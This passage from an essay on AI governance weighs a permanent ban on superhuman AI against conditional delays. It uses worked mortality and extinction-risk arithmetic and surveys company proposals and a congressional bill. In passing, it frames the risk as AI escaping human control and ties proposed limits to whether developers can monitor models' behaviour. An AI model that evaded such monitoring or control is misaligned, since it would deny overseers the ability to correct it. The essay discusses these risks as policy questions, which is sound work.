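The less computing power it takes to build superhuman AI, the closer a ban would have to come to this. As long as building it takes huge data centres, governments can inspect those sites and leave almost everyone else alone. If better algorithms let a small group build it on ordinary computers, enforcement would have to extend to private homes.

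### What a permanent refusal would cost

Aguirre argues that people can have nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without superhuman systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of what he expects AI to do for medicine, science and the poor. His company profits from continued development. They disagree about how much of the benefit only superhuman systems could provide, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

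About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, and nothing weaker could, each year without it would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075 per cent of a world population of 8 billion. A one-year delay would then save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Refusing for 50 years would mean 300 million more deaths, so it would have to lower that chance by more than 3.75 points to save lives on balance.

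On these assumptions, someone who put the danger at 5 per cent would accept the 50-year refusal if it removed the danger entirely. Someone who put it at 1 per cent would accept a delay of at most about 13 years. Counting future generations increases the losses from both extinction and permanent refusal, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing and permanent refusal would deny them the benefits.

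Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argues in the comments on Sharpe's essay that companies that appear to race are simply weighing such costs and benefits differently. He sees no conflict between private and common interests, because a catastrophe would kill the companies' own staff and investors along with everyone else, and the main benefits would be widely shared. But the winner would keep a large share of the profits, and in the ten-firm example the companies raced even though they agreed on all the numbers.

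A permanent ban would also concentrate power. Somebody would have to decide which research to allow, inspect laboratories and punish violators. If the United States and China did this together, they would gain lasting control over other countries' technology. Whoever held the best existing models would keep an advantage that nobody could legally challenge. An enforcer that answered to no one could leave most of humanity unable to steer its own future, which is the outcome the ban was meant to prevent. Superhuman AI in the hands of one company or government would probably concentrate power even more, but a failed attempt to build it might not.

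### Delay with conditions for restarting

A delay that ends when developers meet agreed conditions would avoid some of these drawbacks. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this approach. Aguirre is open to it, writing that humanity could still choose to develop superhuman systems, carefully and together, if some benefits turned out to require them. Sharpe wants governments to agree now on the warning signs that should trigger a pause on frontier AI, though he doesn't think an immediate pause is feasible or quite warranted yet.

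Two leading companies proposed conditions of their own on 30 November 2026. Amodei wants a law that could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, according to InfoCom. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could change as safeguards improved and people became more capable, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limits would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control by building it, but it also considers it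 imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar replied to Amodei that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The companies' own measures so far are small by comparison. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period and has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei calls this delay substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks did before.

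Conditions restrain a company only if someone else judges whether it has met them. What happens when the judges disagree also matters. If work stays suspended until the judges approve a restart, supporters of restraint don't have to do anything to prolong the pause, but if work resumes on a fixed date, they have to win the argument again each time. The Sanders and Casar bill takes the stricter approach in principle, because its pause would end only once the new department had its staff and rules, but a government in a hurry could write weak rules.

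A temporary delay is more likely to last as long as it needs to than a permanent refusal. If safety research took 15 years and the delay had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting until the research was done. A refusal with the same yearly risk would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Governments and companies would also have less reason to cheat if they expected to share the benefits later. But nobody knows how long the research would take. If it took 30 years, the delay's chance of lasting would fall to about 55 per cent, and each new government would have to decide whether to go on waiting.
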